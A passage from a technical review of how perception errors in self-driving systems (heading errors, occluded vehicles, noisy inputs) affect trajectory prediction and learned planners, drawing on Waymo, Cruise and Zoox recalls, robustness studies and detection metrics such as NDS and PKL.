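The direction of travel provides separate evidence of heading. Wang and colleagues use separate filters for position, size and heading. The heading filter receives both the detector's heading and the direction calculated from the vehicle's velocity, arctan(*v*<sub>y</sub>/*v*<sub>x</sub>). On nuScenes, the direction of their velocity estimates was off by 6.3 degrees on average, and by more than 90 degrees in only 0.06 percent of cases.

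This check becomes unreliable at low speed. An error of 0.5 metres per second in the sideways velocity makes the calculated direction wrong by 6 degrees for a car moving at 5 metres per second, and by 45 degrees for a car moving at 0.5 metres per second. The heading of a car just pulling away from the kerb is therefore hard to check, although it is especially important at that moment.

Smoothing a track over time reduces jumps in the estimated velocity but can delay its response to real changes. Wang and colleagues give the example of two cars driving 100 metres apart at 100 km/h when the one in front slows to 60 km/h. Until the tracker registers the change, a planner may predict a constant gap while the real gap shrinks by up to 11 metres per second.

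### Vehicles that drop out of view

When a tracked vehicle has no matching detection, the filter can keep moving its box at the last estimated velocity. Nothing corrects this estimate until the vehicle is detected again. The uncertainty *P* grows with every missed sweep, so the filter gives the first new measurement a large weight.

If a car travelling at 10 m/s disappears behind a truck and immediately brakes at 3 m/s², the tracked box runs ahead of the real car by half the braking rate times the square of the time since braking began.

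| Time out of view | Position if speed stayed constant | True position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.0 m | 1.94 m | 0.06 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 8.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 s | 30 m | 16.5 m | 13.5 m |

Weng and colleagues' tracker keeps an unmatched vehicle for two sweeps, or 0.2 seconds on KITTI, and then deletes it. Keeping vehicles for three sweeps reduced track interruptions only from 15 to 13 and raised false boxes from 365 to 503. Keeping them for one sweep raised track interruptions to 43.

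These settings suit a brief detector failure but not a car that spends three seconds behind a truck, because the ego vehicle should still predict that the car will emerge on the other side. A driving system needs a longer memory for such cases and a way to discard a remembered speed when other evidence contradicts it.

### Heading in a simple motion model

The simplest way to use a heading is to assume that the vehicle keeps its speed *v* and moves in the direction *θ* in which it points. After *t* seconds, its position is

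(*x* + *v t* cos *θ*, *y* + *v t* sin *θ*).

At 5 metres per second, a vehicle covers 15 metres in three seconds. A heading error of 10 degrees shifts its predicted position sideways by 15 × sin 10° = 2.6 metres, but shortens the predicted distance along the road by only 0.23 metres. The sideways error grows in proportion to speed and time.

| Heading error | Sideways error after 3 s at 5 m/s | At 15 m/s |
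|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.5 m | 1.6 m |
| 5° | 1.3 m | 3.9 m |
| 10° | 2.6 m | 7.8 m |
| 20° | 5.1 m | 15.4 m |

An error of 2.6 metres is most of the width of a typical lane. It can make a car that is staying in its lane seem to be moving into the next one, or hide a real lane change. If the heading of a car travelling at 5 metres per second is flipped, the model predicts that after three seconds the car will be 15 metres behind its current position instead of 15 metres ahead, an error of 30 metres.

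If the model also includes a rate of turn, small heading errors can distort its predictions more. A change of 1 degree between two sweeps a tenth of a second apart looks like a turn of 10 degrees per second. If the model continues that turn for three seconds at 5 metres per second, it places a car that is really going straight 3.8 metres to the side of its true path.

A constant position error does not grow like this. If every box is half a metre too far to the left, the estimated velocity is still right and the prediction is half a metre off. But if only the latest position is wrong by half a metre, and the software calculates the velocity from the last two positions, half a second apart, the velocity is wrong by 1 metre per second. After three seconds, the prediction is 3.5 metres off.

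Some trackers avoid using the heading to predict motion. Weng and colleagues' filter stores a separate velocity along each axis, so it moves a box the right way even if the heading is reversed. The assumption that vehicles move where they point is still useful, because wheels resist sliding sideways and a change in heading can be an early sign of a turn. It fails when something else, such as a tow truck, determines where the vehicle goes.

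### Which inputs learned predictors depend on

Learned predictors receive positions, velocities and headings, and can rely on some more than others. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) changed one input at a time in two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and measured how much the average prediction error rose. Nearly all the increase came from changing the most recent position and velocity. Changing any other part of the history, including the heading, raised the error by a median of less than 10 percent for Trajectron++ and less than 167 percent for AgentFormer.

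Wrong positions and headings mislead the predictors mainly because an error in the latest state carries directly into the prediction. Trajectron++ starts its motion model from the latest position and velocity, and AgentFormer uses the latest state to convert its relative predictions into map positions.

Gibson and colleagues scaled each change to half the range of that input in the data, or 40 metres for position and about 200 degrees for heading. A 40-metre error in the current position would ruin almost any prediction, so the ranking doesn't show whether a likely position error is worse than a likely heading error. They also examined each moment of the history separately, but a detector that misreads a parked car may reverse the car's heading in every sweep.

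Two types of predictor became substantially less accurate in a test with a larger share of wrong headings, according to *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026). In that test, a 2023 benchmark, Sánchez and colleagues rotated only the headings of detected road users, by 90 degrees. Some learned predictors therefore seem to depend on heading, even though averages can hide this, as they did for the reversed parked cars in Cui and colleagues' comparison.

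### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. It was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left it sticking out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt. Waymo reported these details to the US road safety regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

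Waymo states that the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had "a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was facing backwards, so this was presumably its front axle, with the wheels turned to one side. When a tow truck drives straight, the wheels trailing on the ground roll in the direction of travel. If they are turned 20 degrees relative to the pickup's body, the body settles at 20 degrees to the road and stays at that angle for as long as the wheels are turned. With 3.5 metres between the axles, the trailing axle runs 3.5 × sin 20° = 1.2 metres to the side of the leading one.

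According to the filing, software released before 20 December 2023 could incorrectly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles and updated all of them between 20 December and 12 January. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

Neither document contains the predicted path or explains how the software calculated it. The recall report lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Waymo doesn't say that the detector missed the pickup, misplaced its box or reversed its heading. The mismatch Waymo describes was a real angle between the two vehicles, so the software may have measured the heading correctly and predicted the wrong path from it.

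Two explanations fit the facts. The pickup's leading end was attached to the tow truck, ahead and to the left, while its trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane. A model that assumes vehicles move along their long axis would have predicted that the pickup would drive forwards and to the left, out of the lane. At 5 metres per second and an angle of 20 degrees, the predicted shift to the left would have been 5.1 metres in three seconds.

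Alternatively, the software may have recognized the two vehicles as a towing combination and predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer does after a turn. Waymo's description of the pickup as "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle" fits this explanation slightly better. Under either explanation, the software would have predicted that the lane would clear, so the ego vehicle would have had little reason to slow down.

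More observations would have helped either model only if the software compared its earlier predictions with what happened next. If it predicts that the pickup will leave the lane in three seconds, and three seconds later the pickup is still there at the same angle, the prediction was wrong. A second car with the same software also hit the same unusual vehicle, which shows that such errors don't occur independently across a fleet.

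### The bus with a hidden front section

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was behind an articulated bus in San Francisco, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane, then slowed and stopped. The car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph. The rear of the bus was directly ahead, and *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, Cruise's account of the collision, describes the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

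Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists three conditions for the failure. The software first had to detect both sections of an articulated vehicle. The rear section then had to block the view of the front section completely. The vehicle also had to slow down close to the Cruise car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing. The software could then calculate that the hidden front section was still moving forwards and that the rear section would follow it.

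It was sensible to model the two sections of an articulated bus as connected, because when the bus turns, the front usually shows where the rear will go. Treating them as separate vehicles could lead to predictions in which the rear drives straight on while the front turns. But the software wrongly let the predicted motion of the front section, which the sensors could no longer detect, override the measured motion of the rear. Because the sections are joined, the rear slowing down is strong evidence that the front is slowing too, but the software apparently did not use that evidence in time.

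The published accounts don't explain how the software predicted the front section's speed, how long it would have kept predicting it, or whether the linked model was learned or written by hand. Cruise says it introduced the relevant part of the software in a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. Weng and colleagues' simple tracker would have deleted the hidden front section after 0.2 seconds, so a system that followed only the visible rear box would probably have braked earlier, though it might have handled a turning bus worse.

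A short delay in braking would have been enough to cause this collision. The real approach speed and braking rate are not public, but suppose the Cruise car approached at 10 metres per second and braked at 6 m/s², and the bus had already stopped. The car hit the bus at 10 mph, or 4.5 metres per second, so it needed another 4.5²/(2 × 6) = 1.7 metres to stop. Starting to brake 0.17 seconds earlier would have avoided the impact, so even a brief error in estimating another vehicle's motion can matter.

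Cruise updated its software within two days and recalled 300 units. Its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles by then with no other collision of this kind, and Cruise reports that such collisions were extremely rare in simulation, even under very similar conditions. A failure this rare is hard to find by driving more miles. It depended on the order in which parts of the bus disappeared from view and on the timing of the braking.

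### A car creeping out of a driveway

Prediction can fail even without an obvious error in a bounding box, as a later recall shows. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car that was edging out of a driveway. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to let it pass (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody was injured.

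Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that another car would enter the robotaxi's lane. The problem arose only above 40 mph, when a vehicle crept towards the lane from a perpendicular driveway and then stopped. The recall covered 270 vehicles, all of which had new software by 17 April.

Nothing in the filing suggests that the car's position or heading was wrong. A car that creeps forward may be about to pull out or about to stop, and its box looks much the same in both cases. A predictor can account for this by giving both futures substantial probability, so that the planner can choose a path that is safe in either. If the predictor gives nearly all the probability to one future, the planner may choose a path that is unsafe in the other.

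Higher speed leaves less room to correct the choice. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 10 metres from 25 mph. This may be why Zoox found the condition only at higher speeds, although the company doesn't give a reason.

### Adding noise to five predictors

Salehi and colleagues added errors to the inputs of five recent predictors to test how sensitive predictors are in general, which recalls can't show because each describes a single event. The test used Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 traffic scenes. Each predictor receives five seconds of every road user's history and outputs six possible paths for the next six seconds, each with a confidence score. The original histories are unusually clean because the dataset's creators corrected them after recording.

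For road users that the ego vehicle's own sensors could detect, the researchers added random errors to position, speed and heading. The typical error grew with distance. At 50 metres, it was 5 centimetres in position, 0.05 metres per second in speed and 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, in heading. For road users that were hidden or too far away, the researchers assumed that the ego vehicle relied on radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. The sender may misjudge its own location, so they added position errors with a typical size of up to 2 metres.

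The table gives results for DeMo++, the most robust of the five. A miss means that all six paths end more than 2 metres from the true position.

| Added noise | Average error, best of six paths | Final error, best of six | Final error, most confident path | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 3.70 m | 12% |
| Onboard sensing only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 4.20 m | 16% |
| Sensing, and 0.5 m in messages | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 5.50 m | 23% |
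| Sensing, and 2 m in messages | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 9.03 m | 33% |

Sensing noise increased DeMo++'s average error by 41 percent. Salehi and colleagues describe all five predictors as relatively robust to this noise, which is fair in comparison with message noise, which raised the predictors' errors up to sixfold. The 41 percent figure may understate the effect on detected vehicles, because the positions of undetected vehicles remained exact in this test.

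The path with the highest confidence score also becomes much less accurate. A planner has to rely on these scores because the best of the six paths can't be identified in advance. With the strongest message noise, the highest-scoring path ended 9 metres from the true position on average. Even for road users that the onboard sensors had detected for more than 90 percent of their history, the final error rose by about 37 percent, so a few poor observations are enough to affect a prediction.

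*Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, tested only DeMo++ and assumed longer-range sensors. Errors rose by factors of 1.3 to 3.9, close to the later results.

Neither study measured the effect of heading errors separately. The sensing noise changed position, speed and heading together, and the message noise changed only position. The sixfold increase therefore mainly reflects position errors, and the studies don't show how much of the smaller increase from sensing noise came from heading errors.

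### Retraining and its limits

To reduce the errors of two of the predictors, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the researchers either smoothed each history with a Kalman filter before prediction or retrained the predictor on histories with added noise. With 2 metres of message noise, the filter still left errors about 2.5 times as high as on clean data for DeMo++ and 4 times as high for Forecast-MAE. Retraining kept errors below about 1.2 times the clean-data level, and below about 1.5 times even with 5 metres of noise, which was more than the training data contained.

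The filter may have been at a disadvantage because its settings assumed a typical position error of 0.30 metres, while the added errors were up to 5 metres. When *R* is too small, *K* is too close to 1 and the filter follows noisy measurements too closely. The researchers chose the settings by trying several, but a filter that adjusted *R* to the actual noise might have done better. The result is therefore strong evidence that retraining works against this kind of noise, but the case against filtering is weaker.

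This random noise is also easier to recognize than many real errors. The researchers drew a new error around zero at every step, ten times a second. With a typical error of 2 metres, a vehicle would seem to jump by almost 3 metres between steps, as if its velocity had changed by 28 metres per second. No real car moves like that, so a predictor can learn to ignore the jumps. The errors also mostly cancel out, and the average of 50 of them is typically only 0.28 metres. But a sender's satellite positioning error usually changes slowly, so it would shift a vehicle's whole recent path by a similar amount.

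The errors involving the towed pickup and the bus were persistent. The pickup was at the same angle in every sweep, so averaging 50 measurements would only have reduced the software's uncertainty about that angle. The mistake was in predicting the pickup's path from its angle, and adding noise to the angle doesn't teach a predictor that a towed vehicle can travel sideways to its own axis. In the Cruise collision, the software's own model generated the false motion of the bus's hidden section. That motion was probably quite smooth, so a predictor trained to discount jittery histories would probably not have discounted it.

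The 1.5-fold limit therefore doesn't apply to failures like these. A more relevant test would rotate a vehicle's heading by the same angle throughout its history, or keep a hidden vehicle's estimated position moving at its last observed speed while the vehicle itself brakes. Sánchez and colleagues' fixed 90-degree turn is closer to this than random noise is, but few detectors would make that error for seconds at a time. Perception error models, which imitate a particular detector's mistakes, could supply more realistic cases if they also reproduce how long each mistake lasts.

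## What learned planners do with a wrong or incomplete scene

A learned planner could in principle compensate for perception errors. If a detector's boxes for trucks tend to be too short, training might teach the planner to keep further away from trucks. The planner could also pass the error on unchanged, or add errors of its own. Which of these happens depends largely on the driving examples it learned from.

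### Learning to drive by imitation

The standard way to train such planners is imitation learning. The training data pairs each scene with the path an expert driver took, and training reduces the distance between the planner's path and the expert's. The expert can be a person or, in a simulator, a program.

A planner can stay close to the expert's path on average and still drive unsafely. Every training example starts from a position the expert reached, but on the road the planner's own output determines where the car goes next. Small deviations can take the car into situations that no example covers, and the errors then grow. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that planners with the same design and data, but different random starting values, imitated the expert almost equally well yet performed very differently in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what it senses next. In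 *Shift & Drift* (2026), imitation planners got much worse when noise disturbed the car's motion, while a planner trained by trial and error in simulation handled the noise better.

A planner trained only on exact boxes also has no experience of boxes that differ from the real vehicle, so it does not learn when to leave more room. Suppose an expert program reads exact positions from the simulator and passes a truck with 40 centimetres to spare. A planner trained on those positions learns to pass the box at 40 centimetres. In the earlier example, a detector that missed a 12-metre truck's 10-degree turn underestimated its sideways reach by 1.02 metres, so this planner would steer into the truck's corner.

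Training the learner on sensor data doesn't solve this if the expert it imitates still uses exact positions. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes two mismatches between them. The expert brakes for vehicles that the learner's sensors can't detect, so the learner gets examples of braking for no visible reason. The expert also leaves very small margins, which are safe only with exact measurements.

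The researchers changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the learner's view, braked for visible hazards nearby, slowed down in poor visibility and enlarged the boxes of oncoming vehicles during turns across traffic. Training the same network on examples from the changed expert raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. They made these changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from wider margins.

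Adding errors to the training data is another option. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested this with simulated robot arms that learned to handle objects from human demonstrations. The arms learned to give the measured object position a weight of

*α* = *V*/(*V* + *s*²),

where *s* is the typical measurement error and *V* is the variance of a second estimate of the object's position. This is the same form as the Kalman filter's weight *K*. The second estimate came from the arm's own position, because the people demonstrating the task had steered the arm towards the object.

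That protection weakened once the trained network controlled the arm. The arm's position then reflected the network's own earlier estimates instead of a person's knowledge of where the object was. In all 15 networks that passed the study's checks, a constant measurement error shifted the arm's aim by more than predicted from *α*. A similar problem could arise in a self-driving car if a vehicle's box is half a metre out of place in every sweep.

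### PlanT 2.0 and the expert's margins

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studies planning without perception errors by giving a learned planner exact boxes for road users in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each box has a heading and a speed, and the planner also receives the route and a simple image of the road layout. The planner is a transformer, a network that relates all its inputs to each other. It outputs 20 points for steering and 8 timed waypoints, covering two seconds, for speed. It learned from about 500,000 examples produced by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program.

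PlanT 2.0 matched its expert on medium-length routes, with a driving score of 74.7 against 73. On routes averaging 12.4 kilometres, it scored 28.6 on a normalized scale, against the expert's 61.6. Its input boxes were exact, so the gap comes from the planner, apart from any effect of a few missing details such as roadside fences.

In some failures, the planner steered around an obstacle but side-swiped it, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The expert used the same steering controller without hitting anything, so Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the collisions to the planned path. The expert passes very close to obstacles, so even a small error in copying its path can cause contact.

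Perception errors would reduce the same margin. If the expert leaves 30 centimetres and the learned path is 20 centimetres closer to the obstacle, the car still gets past. But if the detected box is also 15 centimetres too narrow on that side, the car hits the obstacle. PV-RCNN's average error at close range was about 11 centimetres, though mostly on the cautious side.

PlanT 2.0 also learned to use its own rotation as a signal that the road was clear. In the training data, the expert steers around an obstacle only when no traffic is coming, so a car that has started to turn can always continue. In tests on four scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe, the planned speed rose abruptly to that of normal driving once the ego vehicle was rotated by around 10 to 15 degrees, although the traffic was still there. Training with slightly rotated starting positions had reduced this effect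 but not removed it.

This shortcut could make a brief perception error much more serious. If a parked van hides an oncoming car until the ego vehicle has begun to turn out, the oncoming car's box appears when the ego vehicle's rotation is already biasing the planner towards driving on. As with the robot arms, the planner uses the vehicle's state as evidence about the scene, even though its own earlier output produced that state.

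Late detection could also put the planner in situations it hasn't learned to handle. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle closer to a construction obstacle, the planned path didn't become steep enough to avoid it, because the expert's lane changes were nearly all alike. In a scene where a parked car pulls out, the planner slowed as it approached but planned to drive at 36 km/h once it was less than 6 metres away, because it had never encountered a car pulling out that late.

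Some of these flaws may be specific to CARLA and PDM-Lite. The study also didn't test the effect of wrong boxes, which EMPERROR tests by giving a learned planner realistic detection errors.

### A reasoning model that brakes too late

A planner can also underuse evidence of an obstacle. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA reasoning model for driving. The model takes images from four cameras and the car's own recent motion, writes a short reasoning text and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

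The researchers built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. They counted how many of Alpamayo's paths entered the space occupied by the obstacle. The share was 58.1 percent at six "seen" sites and 65.0 percent at six new ones. They used Alpamayo as released, without training it on either group of sites. The distinction between seen and new sites matters for small decoders that they trained later.

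Closed-loop tests can show whether the car would correct itself as it got closer, which a single planned path can't. In such tests on 24 reconstructions of real drives, adding a stationary car 40 metres ahead raised front collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 33.3 to 75.0). Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a collision, 13 ended in one after the car was added. At the relevant moments, stopping would have taken 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² of braking, compared with 6 m/s² in the earlier examples.

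An inserted car might look unnatural, so a second test used 38 scenes that already had a car ahead. The ego vehicle never touched the car ahead when that car kept moving, but did in 42 percent of the runs where it stopped. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent contact, the ego vehicle slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the runs where the car ahead kept moving, but still hit it in 13.

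Cercola and colleagues trained a simple decoder on the model's internal visual features to test whether the model had registered the obstacle. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the decoder ranked them correctly 99.8 percent of the time. Even so, contact occurred in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late to avoid contact.

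They then tested whether the model was able to generate a safe stop. While it generated a path, they added a penalty for travelling further than

*d*<sub>safe</sub> = *d* − *ℓ* − *L*<sub>ego</sub> − *b*,

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle's centre, *ℓ* half its length, *L*<sub>ego</sub> the distance from the ego vehicle's reference point to its front bumper, and *b* a safety buffer. The model's weights stayed the same.

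| Source of the obstacle's position | Contact rate, seen sites | Contact rate, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty added | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position from the simulator | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Decoded from the model's own features | 16.3% | 11.7% |

With exact positions, the penalty also prevented all 13 collisions in the closed-loop scenes that required braking, so Alpamayo can generate a suitable stop. The remaining contacts at the seen sites all involved obstacles 8 metres away, which left too little room to stop. This suggests that braking could not have prevented about a quarter of the original 58.1 percent.

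The reasoning text had little influence on the path. In one test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of reasoning texts calling for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) separately found that replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate had no measurable effect on its path.

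### Other explanations for the late braking

Even if a decoder detects an obstacle, the model may not represent it as a stopped vehicle blocking the lane. When Cercola and colleagues retrained their decoders on the reconstructed drives, the decoders distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than they distinguished stopped vehicles from moving ones. The model may therefore represent a car but not the fact that it has stopped, which would be a perception failure after all.

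The model could also get the distance wrong. The best decoder's distance estimates at new sites were off by 2.2 metres on average, enough to turn a planned stop into a collision. But using those estimates in the penalty reduced contact from 65.0 to 11.7 percent, so distance errors alone probably don't explain most of the contacts.

Cercola and colleagues argue that the ego vehicle's recent speed dominates the plan. Removing the motion history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because any planner needs the current speed to predict where the car will be. A 5 m/s error in speed becomes a 32-metre error in position over 6.4 seconds, while on a clear road the car may not need to change its plan in response to the images.

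In 273 real recorded scenes, the planned distance varied with the ego vehicle's speed but not with the distance to a stationary object ahead. But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which a good driver would also have passed without braking, so the paired scenes and closed-loop tests are much better evidence.

All the hazards were simulated, and the model may respond better to real ones. Its training data may also contain few similar situations, because human drivers usually slow down well before they get close to a stopped vehicle. As a result, current speed predicts future speed well in ordinary recordings, and a network can learn to rely on it too much.

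Evidence from other models is mixed. Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12 percent of cases whether or not there was a hazard. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other reasoning models still braked weakly for emerging pedestrians after retraining. But in an example from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), a model slowed for a stationary car when it had camera images and drove on without them.

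### Separating planner errors from perception errors

One way to identify a planner's own errors is to replace the planner and leave perception unchanged. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) did this with UniAD, a 2023 end-to-end network that also outputs detected objects and their predicted paths. He replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones and tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs camera images from real drives and adds other cars.

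Nine of the sixteen replacement planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best replacement. UniAD's detections were therefore often good enough for a planner to avoid the car, but its learned planner didn't use them well. Slower driving doesn't fully explain the difference, because the improvement was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

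UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs across all scenarios. In 31 of these, the best replacement planner completed the route, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be perception, planning or both. Running the planners with the simulator's exact boxes would help separate the causes, but Look did not do this.

Replacing the learned planner with a hand-written one didn't help against cars that steered towards the ego vehicle, because UniAD didn't predict the turn and the hand-written planner relied on UniAD's motion predictions. It used correct boxes better than the learned planner did, but it also acted on predictions that were wrong.

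### Does end-to-end training remove box errors?

The argument for end-to-end training is that the planner can use evidence that a list of bounding boxes leaves out. For example, if a vehicle's box is too short, the network's internal features may still contain some evidence of the rest of the vehicle.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that a planner's internal features can carry traces of objects it has not detected. They trained a small network to predict from these features whether the planned path would come too close to another road user, and tested it on four end-to-end planners using nuScenes. Between 10.6 and 20.7 percent of the conflicts involved an object that the planner had not detected. The network ranked these conflicts above safe cases 82 to 89 percent of the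 time, about as well as it ranked conflicts with detected objects.

The features therefore contained signs of danger that were missing from the detected objects, though some may have been general, such as dense traffic. But the planners had those features and still produced the dangerous paths. Adding the geometry of the detected objects and their predicted paths improved the risk estimates for all four planners, so the internal features did not fully replace explicit objects.

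A planner can be competitive without learning to predict boxes. *GGDriver* (2026), trained only by imitation and without perception labels, achieved a closed-loop driving score of 72.2, 26.4 points above UniAD. However, the two networks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to boxes.

End-to-end training doesn't automatically help with hidden vehicles. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 30 percent of road users in nuScenes are completely undetectable at any given moment. SparseDrive, the end-to-end network that Liao and colleagues also used, had an average precision of zero for these road users. Its training labels normally leave them out, so training doesn't teach the network to keep them in its output.

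Papais and colleagues added labels for hidden road users and a memory that carries earlier detections forward. Together, these raised average precision from zero to 0.249. The labels alone raised it only to 0.021, and the memory alone left it at zero.

In 600 samples where a hidden road user came near the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 percent. With rates this low, the difference rests on only a handful of collisions. The average path error also fell, from 0.64 to 0.56 metres, but this was a test on recorded drives, not in closed loop. The added labels assume that hidden road users keep moving smoothly, so they don't cover cases like the Cruise collision, in which the hidden front section of a bus slowed down. (Planners can also follow explicit rules for vehicles that may be hidden.)

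Tests that leave out hidden vehicles can miss these failures. *DriveE2E* (2025) reconstructs traffic from roadside sensors, which also record vehicles that the ego vehicle's cameras miss. Removing those vehicles raised the driving score of VAD, an end-to-end planner, from 62.3 to 64.2. The effect was small, and the same change lowered another planner's score from 48.5 to 46.7.

The case against end-to-end designs is that they make errors harder to find. Gerstenecker and colleagues could test PlanT 2.0 by moving one box, whereas moving a car in camera images means changing many pixels consistently. Look could replace UniAD's planner because UniAD also outputs a list of objects, which a planner trained without perception labels does not.

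The Alpamayo results are the best evidence for this concern. On the 273 real recorded scenes, only 2.5 percent of Alpamayo's paths entered an object's space, so an ordinary test would have given little warning of the 58.1 percent contact rate in the paired scenes. Its reasoning text is readable, but a correct statement that the car should stop is not good evidence that the car will stop.

A system can use richer features and still keep explicit objects for inspection, as Waymo says its system does. But this doesn't show which affects the planned path more when the features and objects conflict. None of these studies tested this directly by changing the length or heading of a partly hidden vehicle's box, leaving the network's other features unchanged, and measuring how far the planned path moved.

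## Measuring which perception errors matter for driving

Average precision depends on how many cars a detector finds, not on which ones. Suppose two detectors each find nine of the ten cars in a scene and report no cars that aren't there. Both have an average precision of 0.9, even if the first missed a car parked 60 metres away, which the ego vehicle may never pass, and the second missed a car 15 metres ahead that has just started to brake.

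Researchers have tried to build scores that distinguish such detectors. Some are based on more detailed measurements of the boxes, and others on running a planner on the boxes to see what effect the errors have.

### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds measures of box quality to average precision. The paper that introduced the dataset, *nuScenes* (2019), defines it as

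NDS = (1/10) [5 mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, *e*))],

where mAP is the average precision over ten object classes and four limits on the distance between centres. The sum runs over five errors *e*, each averaged over the classes. Only detected boxes with a centre within 2 metres of a true one count towards these errors.

| Error | What it measures | No credit from |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | distance between the centres on the ground | 1 m |
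| Size | 1 − IoU after aligning centres and headings | 1 |
| Heading | angle between the headings | 1 radian (57°) |
| Velocity | difference between the velocities | 1 m/s |
| Attribute | share of wrong labels, such as sitting or standing | 1 |

The separate errors can show differences that average precision does not. In 2019, the LiDAR detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4 percent, but their NDS was 45.3 and 38.4 percent. Most of the gap came from velocity. PointPillars had an average velocity error of 0.32 m/s, which added 6.8 of a possible 10 points to its score, while MonoDIS had an error of 1.55 m/s, which added none. The detectors also differed by class, with PointPillars far better at detecting cars (68.4 against 47.8 percent) and MonoDIS far better at detecting bicycles (24.5 against 1.1 percent).

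The five errors give every matched object of a class the same weight, whatever its distance from the ego vehicle, so a centre that is 1 metre off counts the same at 5 metres as at 50. It also counts the same whether the predicted box is too close or too far away. Distance matters only as a cut-off beyond which the benchmark ignores objects. If a detector misses a car completely, the miss lowers mAP but isn't counted in any of the five errors.

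In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles from the ground-truth boxes in each scene. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, fast or slow.

### Comparing planned paths

Philion and colleagues proposed a score that uses a planner to determine which errors matter. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded car paths from nuScenes. The planner receives a map and the boxes from the last two seconds. It outputs the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each 30-centimetre square of the ground at a series of moments over about the next four seconds.

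To score a detector, the software runs the planner twice, once with the true boxes and once with the detected ones. It then compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

*P*(*x*) is the probability of position *x* given the true boxes, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability given the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is the sum of *D* over all future moments. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse.

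A simplified planner might assign probabilities to only two positions, stopped behind the car ahead or further down the road. With the true boxes, the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. If the detector misses the car ahead, they might change to 10 and 90 percent, and *D* is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. If the detector misses the distant parked car instead, they might change to 89 and 11 percent, and *D* is only 0.0005.

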